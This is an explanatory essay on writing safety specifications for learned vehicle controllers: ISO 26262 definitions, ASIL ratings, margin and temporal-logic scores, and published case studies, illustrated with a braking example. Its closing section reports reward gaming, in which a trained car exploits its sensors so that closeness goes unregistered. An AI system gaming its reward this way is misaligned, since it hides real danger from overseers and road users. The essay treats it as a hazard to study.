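# Safety specifications as constraints on trajectories, and ISO 26262 for learned controllers

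## What ISO 26262 asks for, and what a learned controller is

A safety specification for a machine is a precise statement of what the machine may do over time. Control engineers often write one as a constraint on trajectories, which for a car allows some sequences of positions and speeds and forbids others, such as any in which the car hits an obstacle. For the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, car manufacturers follow ISO 26262, an international standard that defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and sets out a development process for achieving it. Both approaches are relevant when a manufacturer wants to use a learned controller, meaning one whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error. Researchers can test or prove that such a controller meets a trajectory constraint, but this doesn't establish how much of ISO 26262 they have satisfied.

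### The closed loop

A controller and the thing it controls form a loop. The state is the list of quantities that describes the system at one moment; for a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. The controller reads the state and chooses an action, such as a braking force. The action changes the state, along with whatever disturbances are at work, and the controller reads the state again. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, write the loop as a differential equation. With $s$ for the state, $a$ for the action and $d$ for the disturbance, it is

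$$\dot{s}(t) = f(s(t), a(t), d(t)), \qquad a(t) = \pi(s(t)).$$

The function $f$ describes the physics by giving the rate at which the state changes. The function $\pi$ is the policy, or controller, which turns a state into an action. The disturbance covers outside influences such as wind, and errors in $f$, such as when a car weighs more than the model assumes. A starting state, a policy and a disturbance together determine one trajectory, the sequence of states that the system passes through. The same policy produces a different trajectory if the starting state or the disturbance changes, so one good run is weak evidence about the policy.

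In a classical controller, an engineer writes $\pi$ down as a formula. In a learned one, $\pi$ is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs resemble recorded driving, or until they earn a high reward in simulation. The weights normally stay fixed after that, and the network maps each state to an action, but there is no written design for this mapping. As Hess and colleagues point out, much of what the controller does is implicit in its training data, so any argument for its safety depends on whether the data covered the situations that matter, and dangerous edge cases are rare and expensive to collect.

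Their paper also supplies a braking problem small enough to work by hand, and it serves as the running example from here on. A car is at position $x$, negative before an obstacle at $x = 0$, and moves at speed $v$. Its action is the acceleration $a$, so

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad |a| \le 5\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The car starts 8 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, about 22 km/h. The learned controller outputs $a = 0$ in every state, which represents a network that does not react to the obstacle. The position is then $x(t) = -8 + 6t$, and the car hits the obstacle after 1.33 seconds.

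Full braking at any point before $x = -3.6$ m would have prevented this, because stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$, which is 3.6 m at 6 m/s. The car passes that point 0.73 seconds after the start. If a disturbance such as a slippery road limits braking to 3 m/s², stopping takes 6 m and the last chance to brake comes after 0.33 seconds. The example also leaves out estimation error, because Hess and colleagues assume that the controller knows the state and the obstacle's position exactly. A real car has to estimate both from noisy sensors.

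### The standard's definition of safety

ISO published ISO 26262 in 2011 as the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. The first edition covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles, but not mopeds. A third is in preparation, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gives 2027 as the earliest likely release date.

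ISO 26262 is not a law in the United States or the European Union, but it has indirect legal force, according to Schildbach (2018) in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. A manufacturer in the EU is liable for damage caused by defects even when it was not at fault. Some countries, including Germany, make an exception if the manufacturer proves that it could not have avoided or noticed the defect given the state of technology at delivery. Experts treat ISO 26262 as a more or less complete record of that state for functional safety. Courts had hardly tested any of this when Schildbach wrote.

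ISO sells the standard, so researchers mostly argue over quoted passages. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the 2018 edition's definitions, which build on one another. Harm is physical injury or damage to persons. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item, which is the system or group of systems under development. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a given context, "according to valid societal moral concepts". Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and functional safety is the part of it that concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

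Nothing in this chain refers to a trajectory. The threshold is a social judgement about risk, based on the principle, which Schildbach stresses, that nobody can eliminate all risk in practice. A trajectory constraint is much stricter in that a single collision violates it, but much narrower in that it covers only the quantities someone included in the state.

In ISO 26262, "malfunctioning" means a failure, or unintended behaviour, measured against the design intent. Koopman and Widen observe that this definition implicitly treats a system as safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes functional safety as "looking inwards", because the engineer looks for components that fail. In the braking example, the design intent includes stopping for obstacles, so driving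 into one counts here as a malfunction, although a network that runs exactly as trained has no broken part, and hazards without a fault belong to a companion standard, ISO 21448.

### From item definition to safety case

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 work down one side of a V, refining requirements until they are detailed enough to build from, and then up the other, verifying what they built against each level of requirement in turn.

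The first document is the item definition, which describes what the function does at the level of the vehicle, where its limits are and how it interacts with its surroundings. As Schildbach explains, the system behind an item must contain at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, so a neural network alone is never the item. In the example, the item would be something like automatic speed control in town, including the radar and the brakes.

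The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The engineers list possible malfunctions, using brainstorming, field experience or structured methods, and identify operating situations where each one could hurt someone. A hazard combined with an operating situation is a hazardous event. For example, the hazard "the item does not brake on demand" becomes a hazardous event when combined with the situation "the car approaches a pedestrian in town". For each hazardous event, the engineers write at least one safety goal, a top-level requirement to prevent the malfunction or reduce its consequences. In this example, the goal could be that missing braking shall not cause the car to reach an obstacle in its path.

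That sentence tells a programmer very little, and the remaining levels fill it in. A functional safety requirement assigns the goal to some function, for instance a supervisor that notices when the controller ought to be braking and is not. A technical safety requirement ties that function to particular hardware and software: which sensor supplies the distance, how often the supervisor computes the stopping distance, how soon the brakes must respond. Software and hardware requirements then specify the individual components. (The wording of these requirements is illustrative and comes from no real project.)

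Real projects produce many safety requirements. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) completed the concept phase for ordinary car brakes with antilock, traction and stability control. They derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for the control module, pedal assembly, wheel speed sensors, power supply and other parts. The system had no learned component, and a human driver controlled it.

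Safety validation is the last technical step on the way up the V. Ploeg and colleagues quote its definition as assurance, from examination and tests, that the safety goals are sufficient and that the vehicle achieves them. A proof that the car never passes $x = 0$ could support the claim that the vehicle achieves that goal, but it cannot show that the goal was the right one.

The developer gathers all this in a safety case, an argument that the item is functionally safe, supported by documents and results from development. Koopman and Widen argue that these cases usually leave a gap, because the industry tends to assess hazards one at a time and call the system safe once no single hazard carries unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risk of the whole vehicle.

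### Severity, exposure and controllability

Engineers also use the HARA to decide how much effort to put into each safety goal. They rate every hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, whether or not anything goes wrong. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

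The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which Schildbach calculates by adding them. A total of 10, the maximum, means ASIL D; 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B and 7 means ASIL A. If the total is 6 or less, or if any of the three ratings is zero, the event is labelled QM ("quality management") instead of being given an ASIL, and ordinary good engineering practice is enough. ISO defines an ASIL as a level that specifies which requirements and safety measures a developer has to apply, with D the most stringent, and not as a measured probability of failure.

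The result for the braking example depends heavily on details that the equations omit. The ratings below are illustrative, and a real assessment team might well choose others.

| Situation in which the car fails to brake | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian ahead, nobody able to take over | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Pedestrian ahead, alert driver with a foot near the brake | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
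| Occupied car ahead, belted passengers, nobody able to take over | S1 | E4 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Empty parked car ahead, nobody aboard either vehicle | S0 | E4 | C3 | none (a zero rating) | QM |

All four rows have the same trajectory, with identical position and speed at every instant, and violate the same constraint. Yet the required rigour ranges from the highest level to none. A number computed from $x$ and $v$ cannot reproduce this range, because the rows differ in who is at $x = 0$ and who is at the pedal.

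*Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) gives percentages that make the choice between C2 and C3 less arbitrary. C2 could mean that 90 to 99 per cent of drivers can avert the hazard, and C3 that fewer than 90 per cent can. In the example, the choice then depends on whether nine in ten drivers would brake fully within 0.73 seconds. C3 seems the safer assumption for drivers who had left braking to the automation. Without a driver, nobody is there to brake, which is why Schildbach expects C3, and therefore high ASILs, for automated vehicles in general.

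In the bus study, severity and exposure were higher because city buses carry standing passengers and drive among pedestrians, but trained drivers improved controllability, so most ASILs were about the same as for cars. Steering hazards were the exception, at ASIL C for buses and ASIL B for cars. Becker and colleagues warn that this balance may not hold without a trained driver. They also found no guidance in ISO 26262 on whether to rate exposure for vehicles in general or for a bus on a particular route. Driving over railway tracks, for example, is rare for vehicles in general but routine for a bus whose route crosses them.

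Papers on learned control often use two of these terms more broadly than ISO 26262 does. In the standard, harm means harm to people, so a wrecked car alone does not count. Hess and colleagues include damage to property and the environment. UL 4600, a separate American standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes injury to animals, but uses the term "loss".

The second term is controllability. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's glossary, refers in its definition to "timely reactions of the persons involved", who may include someone other than the driver, such as a pedestrian who jumps aside. Hess and colleagues instead define controllability as the capability of a system to keep hazardous behaviour from causing harm, so a device that brakes by itself improves it. Under the narrower Ansys definition, the device does not improve controllability because it doesn't change what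 people can do. It is a safety mechanism that helps to meet the safety goal, and it leaves the rating that produced the goal unchanged. A paper's claim that its method raises controllability therefore usually needs restating before it can be used in a HARA.

### Safe states, time limits and hardware failure rates

Many safety mechanisms detect a fault and move the item to a safe state. In ISO 26262, a safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk, such as "function off, warning light on". This differs from a "state" in control engineering, because a safe state need not correspond to any particular position or speed.

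In older systems, the safe state was often to switch the function off. If stability control shuts down, the driver can still steer and brake. Schildbach calls this a tacit assumption of the 2011 edition and argues that it fails for automated vehicles, which have to keep operating after a fault. The example supports his argument, since switching off the faulty controller leaves the car rolling towards the obstacle at 6 m/s. Stopping short of the obstacle is the obvious alternative, but whether that is safe depends on the surroundings. Koopman and Widen note that a vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can raise the risk for others by blocking a fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and the count later rose to 74.

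The mechanism also has to act quickly enough. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If the fault is the missing brake command at the start and the event is the collision, the interval in the example is 1.33 seconds. A supervisor has less time than that because braking takes distance, so full braking must begin within 0.73 seconds. Both times shrink as speed rises. At 8 m/s from the same starting point, the collision comes after 1 second and full braking must begin within 0.2 seconds. At 9 m/s, stopping takes 8.1 m, which is more than the distance available, so no supervisor could prevent the collision. A real project therefore has to set the limit from the worst situation it means to cover, rather than from a single convenient starting state.

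ISO 26262 does set some numerical targets, and they are easy to misapply. Hardware fails at random, for example when a logic gate gives a wrong value for one cycle or sticks permanently. Engineers count such faults in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one fault in a billion hours of operation. Schildbach gives the target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B. Designers treat this figure as a budget. If the control unit's manual lists 3 FIT, that leaves 7 FIT for the remaining hardware behind an ASIL D goal. At exactly 10 FIT, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have about three such failures a year in total.

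These targets do not apply to software, because software does not wear out or fail at random. Its errors are systematic. They come from wrong requirements or coding mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. Duplication offers limited protection, because independent teams can make the same errors when writing the same program, as they did in experiments Schildbach cites. Exhaustive testing is infeasible. ISO 26262 therefore relies on a disciplined development process for software, with more rigor required at higher ASILs.

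A trained network with fixed weights falls on the software side of this line. The controller in the example fails every time it starts 8 m away at 6 m/s, even on flawless hardware, so running it on a 10 FIT processor would not prevent the failure. The proven-in-use argument does attach a failure rate to software. It lets a developer rely on field experience if the observed incident rate is low enough, which according to Schildbach means 1 FIT for ASIL D and 1,000 FIT for ASIL A. The candidate must be identical, or very nearly identical, to something already released and in operation. A developer who retrains a network every few months would probably struggle to meet that condition, even if each version drove better than the last.

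## Turning a safety goal into a number for a state, a trajectory or a policy

A safety goal is a sentence, such as "missing braking shall not cause the car to reach an obstacle in its path". To check a controller against it by computer, someone must first decide what to measure. Researchers usually assign a number to each state, combine those numbers into a score for the whole trajectory, and combine the scores of many trajectories into one score for the policy. Each step can be done in several reasonable ways, and the choice can change which of two controllers is rated safer.

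### Margins for single states

The number for a state comes from a margin function $l$, which is positive inside the constraint set and negative outside it. The constraint set $\mathcal{K}$ contains the states that do not themselves count as a violation. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, link the two by requiring

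$$s \in \mathcal{K} \iff l(s) \ge 0.$$

They point out that such a function always exists, because signed distance is one. This is the distance from the current state to the nearest violating state or, if the system is already in violation, minus the distance back to the constraint set. For the braking car, the margin is $l(x, v) = -x$, which is 8 m at the start, zero at contact and negative beyond the front of the obstacle.

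A margin of zero belongs to the constraint set, so contact still counts as allowed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) builds a clearance into the function, so that zero means there is no clearance left rather than that a collision has occurred. With half a metre of clearance, the car's margin would be $-x - 0.5$.

The constraint set fixes the sign of $l$ but not its size. For a moving car, $l$ could also be the time to collision at the current speed, $-x/v$, which has the same sign as $-x$. A car 8 m away at 6 m/s has 1.33 seconds left, and a car 5 m away at 2 m/s has 2.5 seconds. The first car is safer when measured by distance but less safe when measured by time, although both functions describe the same constraint.

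### Scores for a trajectory

The crudest score records only whether the trajectory ever left the constraint set. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, write it as a product over time steps,

$$\prod_{k=0}^{N} \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{K}}(s_k),$$

where each factor is 1 if the state at step $k$ lies in the constraint set and 0 if it does not. One bad step makes the whole product zero.

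Fisac and colleagues score a trajectory by the smallest margin reached at any time, $\min_{t \ge 0} l(s(t))$. Immediate full braking stops the car in 3.6 m, so the smallest margin is 4.4 m. Braking at 4 m/s² stops it in 4.5 m, which leaves 3.5 m. Without braking, the margin is $8 - 6t$, which turns negative after 1.33 seconds.

A summed cost adds a penalty $c(s_k)$ over all steps, often 1 for each step in violation and 0 otherwise. The table compares these scores over two seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. It includes a car that brakes fully but only after 0.8 seconds, which is slightly too late.

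| Behaviour | Ever in violation? | Smallest margin | Steps in violation | Impact speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² at once | no | 4.4 m | 0 | none |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² at once | no | 3.5 m | 0 | none |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.8 s | yes | −0.4 m | 4 | 2 m/s |
| Never brakes | yes | −4.0 m | 7 | 6 m/s |

The negative margins need some care because the equations of motion do not contain the obstacle. The simulated car drives through it, and the margin of the car that never brakes would reach −10 m after three seconds. The crash at 6 m/s has nine times the kinetic energy of the crash at 2 m/s, but neither the margins nor the step counts have that ratio.

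Many requirements involve more than staying out of a forbidden region, and for these researchers often use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, introduce its main operators, "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$), which can carry a time window. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory. Its robustness value $\rho$ adds a measure of how clearly it is true or false, and simple rules build this value up from the margins:

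$$\rho(l \ge 0,\, t) = l(s(t))$$

$$\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\ \rho(\psi, t)\big)$$

$$\rho(\Box_{[p,q]}\,\varphi,\, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+p,\ t+q]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

$$\rho(\Diamond_{[p,q]}\,\varphi,\, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+p,\ t+q]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

"And" takes the smaller of two values, because both parts have to hold, and "or" takes the larger. "Not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value in the window, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive result means the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one means it does not. The smallest-margin score is the robustness of "always $l \ge 0$".

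Suppose the car must stay in front of the obstacle for two seconds and, at some moment within them, slow to 0.5 m/s or less:

$$\big(\Box_{[0,2]}\ {-x} \ge 0\big) \wedge \big(\Diamond_{[0,2]}\ 0.5 - v \ge 0\big).$$

Under full braking, the "always" part scores 4.4 m. The car stops after 1.2 seconds, so the "eventually" part scores 0.5 m/s, and the whole formula scores 0.5. Braking at 4 m/s² gives 3.5 m and 0.5 m/s, so the formula again scores 0.5. The overall score doesn't reflect the 0.9 m difference between the two braking levels because the rule for "and" compares metres with metres per second and keeps the smaller number. Rescaling the margins helps only if somebody can say how many metres should count the same as one metre per second.

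### Scores for a policy

Because one policy can produce many trajectories, its score has to combine many trajectory scores.

The most cautious method uses the worst case. Fisac and colleagues frame this as a game in which the controller picks actions to make the smallest margin as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent picks disturbances to make it as small as possible. The resulting value is the one the best possible controller achieves, so a particular learned policy can match it but not beat it. In the example, suppose the opponent chooses a slippery road that limits braking to 3 m/s². The car that commands 5 m/s² and the car that commands 4 m/s² now both brake at 3 m/s² and stop 2 m short. Their difference on a dry road doesn't affect this score.

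A worst-case score also depends on which disturbances the opponent may choose. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², stopping takes 9 m and even immediate braking ends in a collision, so a score of 2 m computed without ice does not hold on that road. If the engineer adds ice to the allowed disturbances, both cars score −1 m, however rare ice is. Fisac and colleagues describe the same dilemma for learning robots, since wide bounds on the disturbances restrict what the robot may do and narrow bounds can void the guarantee.

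The probability of violation takes rarity into account. If one road in 1,000 has such ice and the others are dry, either car fails with probability 0.001. For a system with random transitions, Schmid and Lygeros compute the probability of staying in the constraint set by working backwards from the last step $N$:

$$V_N(s) = \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{K}}(s), \qquad V_k(s) = \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{K}}(s)\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(s_{k+1}) \mid s_k = s,\ \pi\big].$$

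A state's value is the probability that the system stays inside the constraint set from that step through the last one. At the last step, the value is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. At each earlier step, it is 0 outside the set and otherwise the average of the next step's values, weighted by the probability of each next state under the policy. The violation probability is one minus the value at the first step. Using the best or worst available action at each step, instead of the policy's action, gives the highest or lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve. If the lowest probability is high, a system with a learned controller is likely to stay safe whatever the network does.

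These probabilities mean little without a time horizon. If every step carries a 0.001 chance of violation, the chance over 100 steps is already about 9.5 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the run gets longer. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, note that the long-run probability of staying safe is typically zero from every state unless some policy can avoid failure with certainty, which makes it useless for comparisons. They measure how fast it falls instead. After enough steps, the probability of having stayed safe behaves like

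$$C\,\phi(s)\,\lambda^{k},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that grades the policy, and $\phi(s)$ grades the starting state. They illustrate this on a grid where each move follows the policy's arrow with probability 0.6 and goes wrong in one of four ways with probability 0.1 each. Three starting cells have different chances of survival, but the chances eventually shrink at the same rate. A factor very close to 1 can still be poor. With steps of 0.1 seconds, $\lambda = 0.9999$ leaves a chance of roughly 3 per cent of getting through an hour, if the starting state makes little difference.

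Jang and colleagues also object to using margin-type values as a stand-in for probability, because the two are not calibrated to each other. In the car example, suppose the real stopping distance is normally distributed around the predicted one, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Full braking, with its margin of 4.4 m, then fails about 5 times in a million, and braking at 4 m/s², with a margin of 3.5 m, fails about 230 times in a million. With a standard deviation of 3 m, the failure rates are 7 and 12 per cent. The risks at the same two margins therefore differ fortyfold in the first case and less than twofold in the second.

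Research on reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, often uses the expected summed cost. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward $r$. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ and a limit $b$, and asks for the policy that solves

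$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k, a_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c(s_k, a_k)\Big] \le b.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, reduces the weight of later steps. This is convenient for training algorithms but odd for safety, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, a violation ten seconds into the run counts for about a third of one at the start. The limit $b$ must come from a source other than ISO 26262, because the standard's numerical failure targets are for random hardware faults.

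Tail risk lies between the average and the worst case. A common measure, conditional value at risk, is the average cost over a set fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst 1 per cent.

### One pair of policies, several rankings

Suppose two policies are each run 1,000 times and cost is not discounted. Policy A violates the constraint for 10 steps in a single run, while policy B violates it for one step in each of 10 runs. Both accumulate 10 violating steps, so both have an expected cost of 0.01 per run and satisfy a limit of $b = 0.01$.

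| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected summed cost | 0.01 | 0.01 | equal |
| Probability of violation | 0.001 | 0.01 | A |
| Average cost of the worst 1 in 1,000 runs | 10 | 1 | B |
| Average cost of the worst 1 in 100 runs | 1 | 1 | equal |

If a violation is a collision, A is clearly preferable. It crashes a tenth as often, and the number of steps a simulated car spends inside an obstacle has no physical meaning. If a violation means following the car in front too closely, B may be better, because ten brief lapses could be less dangerous than one that lasts a full second. The choice of score therefore depends on what the constraint represents. A paper that reports only an expected cost omits how many runs had a violation, which a safety engineer would need to know first.

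### Writing a safety goal as a formula

Goals in functional safety usually concern the response to a fault: always, if a fault occurs, the item reaches a safe state within a time $T$. In temporal logic this becomes

$$\Box\big(\text{fault} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,T]}\ \text{safe state}\big).$$

Sogokon and colleagues call the version without a deadline the response pattern and describe it as very common. Without a deadline, no finite test can show that the formula is false, because the system might still reach the safe state after the test ends.

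$T$ can be no longer than the fault-tolerant time interval, which is 1.33 seconds in the braking example. The longest allowable $T$ depends on what "safe state" means. If it means standstill, $T$ can be the full 1.33 seconds, but the car needs 1.2 seconds to stop, so the supervisor has to start braking within 0.13 seconds. If it means an emergency mode with the brakes fully applied, $T$ can be 0.73 seconds, and the car comes to rest 1.93 seconds after the fault. Both formulas prevent the collision, but the supervisor has more than five times as long to react under the second.

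The formula has other gaps. A supervisor that brakes for a tenth of a second and then releases the brakes satisfies it, so an engineer would normally also require the item to remain in the safe state. A run without any fault also satisfies it, so a thousand fault-free test drives are no evidence that the item handles faults correctly, and testers have to inject faults.

A learned controller can fail without any broken part to set a fault flag, so it isn't obvious what should count as the fault. The engineer can define the trigger in terms of the state, for example "the stopping distance is nearly as long as the distance to the obstacle, and the controller is not braking". This condition covers the failure whatever its cause, but it no longer describes the kind of fault that ISO 26262 is mainly about. Sogokon and colleagues place collision avoidance, the most common formal specification in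 the literature, under "nominal safety" rather than functional safety. Nominal safety concerns the vehicle's decisions when nothing has failed.

### Published translations

Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, translated the safety requirements for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or at a distance from the car ahead. The requirements come from ISO's standard for that function, not from ISO 26262. The main one concerns time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, which must never fall below a minimum when the lead car is near. With $h$ for the gap and $v$ for the speed, the researchers wrote three formulas:

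- always $v \le h/1.7$, so the headway is at least 1.7 seconds;
- always $h \ge 4$ m;
- always $h \ge 0$, so there is no crash.

At 20 m/s, the headway formula requires a gap of 34 m. The 4 m rule is stricter only below about 2.4 m/s. The complete specification also limits the wheel force to a comfortable range, which caps braking at about 2.9 m/s², although the model car could physically brake at about 7.9 m/s². Emergency braking would therefore violate the specification, even if it prevented a crash.

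Chou and colleagues then tested several controllers against a simulated lead car whose accelerations they had chosen to provoke violations. Two simple controllers differed only in how strongly they corrected speed errors. For starting states in the interior of the region they sampled, the share of tests with a violation was:

| Formula | Weak correction | Strong correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headway of at least 1.7 s | 100% | 21% |
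| Gap of at least 4 m | 88% | 100% |
| No crash | 62% | 9% |
| Complete specification | 100% | 100% |

The weakly correcting controller does slightly better on the 4 m formula than the stronger one, but it crashed about seven times as often. The complete specification does not distinguish them. Both controllers aim for a speed proportional to the gap, so the stronger one presumably approaches a stopped car at walking pace and ends up less than 4 m behind it, which violates the formula without causing a crash. The difference in crashes is visible only because the researchers also reported the three formulas separately.

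Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, worked from safety goals defined according to ISO 26262. They examined the part of a BMW vehicle control system that decides which control units are in charge after a failure. This logic switches between a normal mode and three fallback modes. For each failure or pair of failures, the requirements specified a target mode that the logic had to activate within a set time. These requirements have the same form as the response formula, with "target mode" in place of "safe state".

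The team modeled the control units in discrete steps of 10 milliseconds and wrote 38 formulas. They checked these with a model checker, a program that explores a model's possible behaviors and either confirms a formula or produces a counterexample. The 42 failure states gave 1,806 cases, counting single failures and ordered pairs. The first attempts ran out of memory or took hours for a single case, so the team limited the search to 70 steps, or 0.7 seconds of operation. Checking all the cases then took about 30 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores.

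The result covers only those 70 steps. The model also updates all control units at once, whereas the real ones take turns, so the search could miss errors that depend on their order. The paper gives no fault-tolerant time interval, so readers can't compare the deadlines with the time available before a hazardous event. The system is conventional switching logic rather than a learned controller, which helped a great deal because its specification listed the states and transitions the team needed for the model.

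Even so, the specification left open whether the order of two failures matters and whether they have to overlap, and the team had to agree on answers before it could write the formulas. Fritzsch and colleagues cite similar trouble at the truck maker Scania, where Nyberg and colleagues found the documents they were supposed to verify against "highly ambiguous". Sogokon and colleagues describe the same problem in traffic law, where Rizaldi and colleagues had to decide what it means to "endanger" another road user before they could formalise German overtaking rules. Each such decision becomes part of the specification, so proving that a system meets the specification does not check whether the decision was a good one.

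### What the formula leaves out

The braking formula does not include severity or exposure, so it gives the same margin to situations that the earlier hazard assessment rated anywhere from ASIL D to QM. Researchers can account for some differences in severity by hand, as Chou and colleagues did when they counted crashes separately because they considered a crash more severe than a short gap. Exposure is harder to account for, because a violation probability reflects how often a situation occurs only if the test runs contain it as often as real roads do, and a worst-case score does not reflect it at all.

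An engineer can reply that the formula was never meant to include the severity and exposure ratings, and for those two ratings the reply seems right. The ASIL already reflects both and stays attached to the safety goal, so the formula only has to state the goal precisely. Each hazard gets its own constraint.

Formal constraints do not cover hazards that nobody listed, since nobody has written a formula for them. Koopman and Widen argue that autonomous vehicles may face many hazards that are each very rare, so that a substantial share of the risk remains after developers have dealt with every hazard they could think of. Robotaxis in San Francisco have dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along the street. A constraint on the distance to cars and pedestrians would not have covered either event.

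Adding up the risk from several safety goals is also a problem. If a vehicle has eight safety goals and violates each on one trip in 100,000, it could violate at least one on as many as eight trips in 100,000. Joining the eight formulas with "and" does not produce this sum, because the robustness rule keeps only the smallest value. A policy that comes close to violating all eight goals can score the same as a policy that comes close to violating one. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600, unlike ISO 26262, highly recommends computing the sum.

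One proposal would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, of which sufficiently low risk is only one. Some of these constraints would translate well into formulas, such as a requirement to leave the travel lane whenever a fire engine with active lights and siren is near. A constraint on how harm is distributed would be harder to translate. For example, many people would reject a hypothetical technology that halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, yet no single trajectory violates a constraint against that outcome, because it concerns the pattern of harm across a whole fleet.

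### Margins that measure the wrong thing

Even for a hazard that is on the list, a policy can score well and still do harm if the margin function is unsuitable. Distance alone is a common choice, and Derajić shows its weakness with a robot approaching a wall. The robot's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, but the distance margin does not depend on speed. In the car example, a car 3 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s has a margin of 3 m but can no longer avoid the collision, while a car parked 1 m away has a margin of 1 m and is safe. Subtracting the braking distance gives $-x - v^2/10$ for a car moving forwards. The margin is then −0.6 m for the first car and still 1 m for the second.

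That correction deals only with the obstacle in front. Suppose another car follows 9.5 m behind, also at 6 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The follower needs 13.5 m to stop. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², it moves forward 4.5 m, and the follower stops half a metre behind it. If it brakes fully, at 5 m/s², it moves forward only 3.6 m, and the follower hits it at about 1.8 m/s. Full braking leaves the larger margin in front, 4.4 m against 3.5 m, but causes a collision. A training algorithm that rewarded a larger margin would therefore push the policy towards full braking. Including the gap behind in the margin would fix this case.

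Scores that stop at the first violation have a different weakness, which is that they ignore any harm that follows. Jang and colleagues treat a run as over once the system leaves the constraint set, which is reasonable for estimating the probability of a first failure. But Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. A score that records only whether a violation occurred would be no better if the robotaxi had stayed where it stopped, because the run had already failed at the first contact.

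The margin also depends on where the state comes from. Another robotaxi in their account followed an articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its rear half and drove into the back of it. A margin computed from the robotaxi's tracking data would have given the distance to the front half, and could have stayed positive throughout the crash.

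## What analyses of the standard's text found about machine learning

A trajectory score depends only on what the car does, but ISO 26262 also sets requirements for how developers specify, review and test the software. Part 6, on software, lists the methods they should use. Two studies from the University of Waterloo examined which of these requirements still make sense when training replaces programming. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed all ten parts of the standard and found five areas where a learned component needs different treatment from ordinary software. These are the hazards it can create, the faults that cause them, the use of training data in place of a specification, the share of the system that is learned, and the required software techniques. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then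 assessed every requirement in Part 6 and proposed changes where they found gaps.

### New hazards, ordinary failures

Reinforcement learning creates its own hazards, because the policy learns whatever earns reward. Salay and colleagues describe a car that is penalised during training for driving too close to others. It could avoid the penalty through reward gaming, by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. In the braking example, a policy that games its reward would approach the obstacle in a way that makes the radar lose it. The measured margin would stay positive while the true margin fell to zero.

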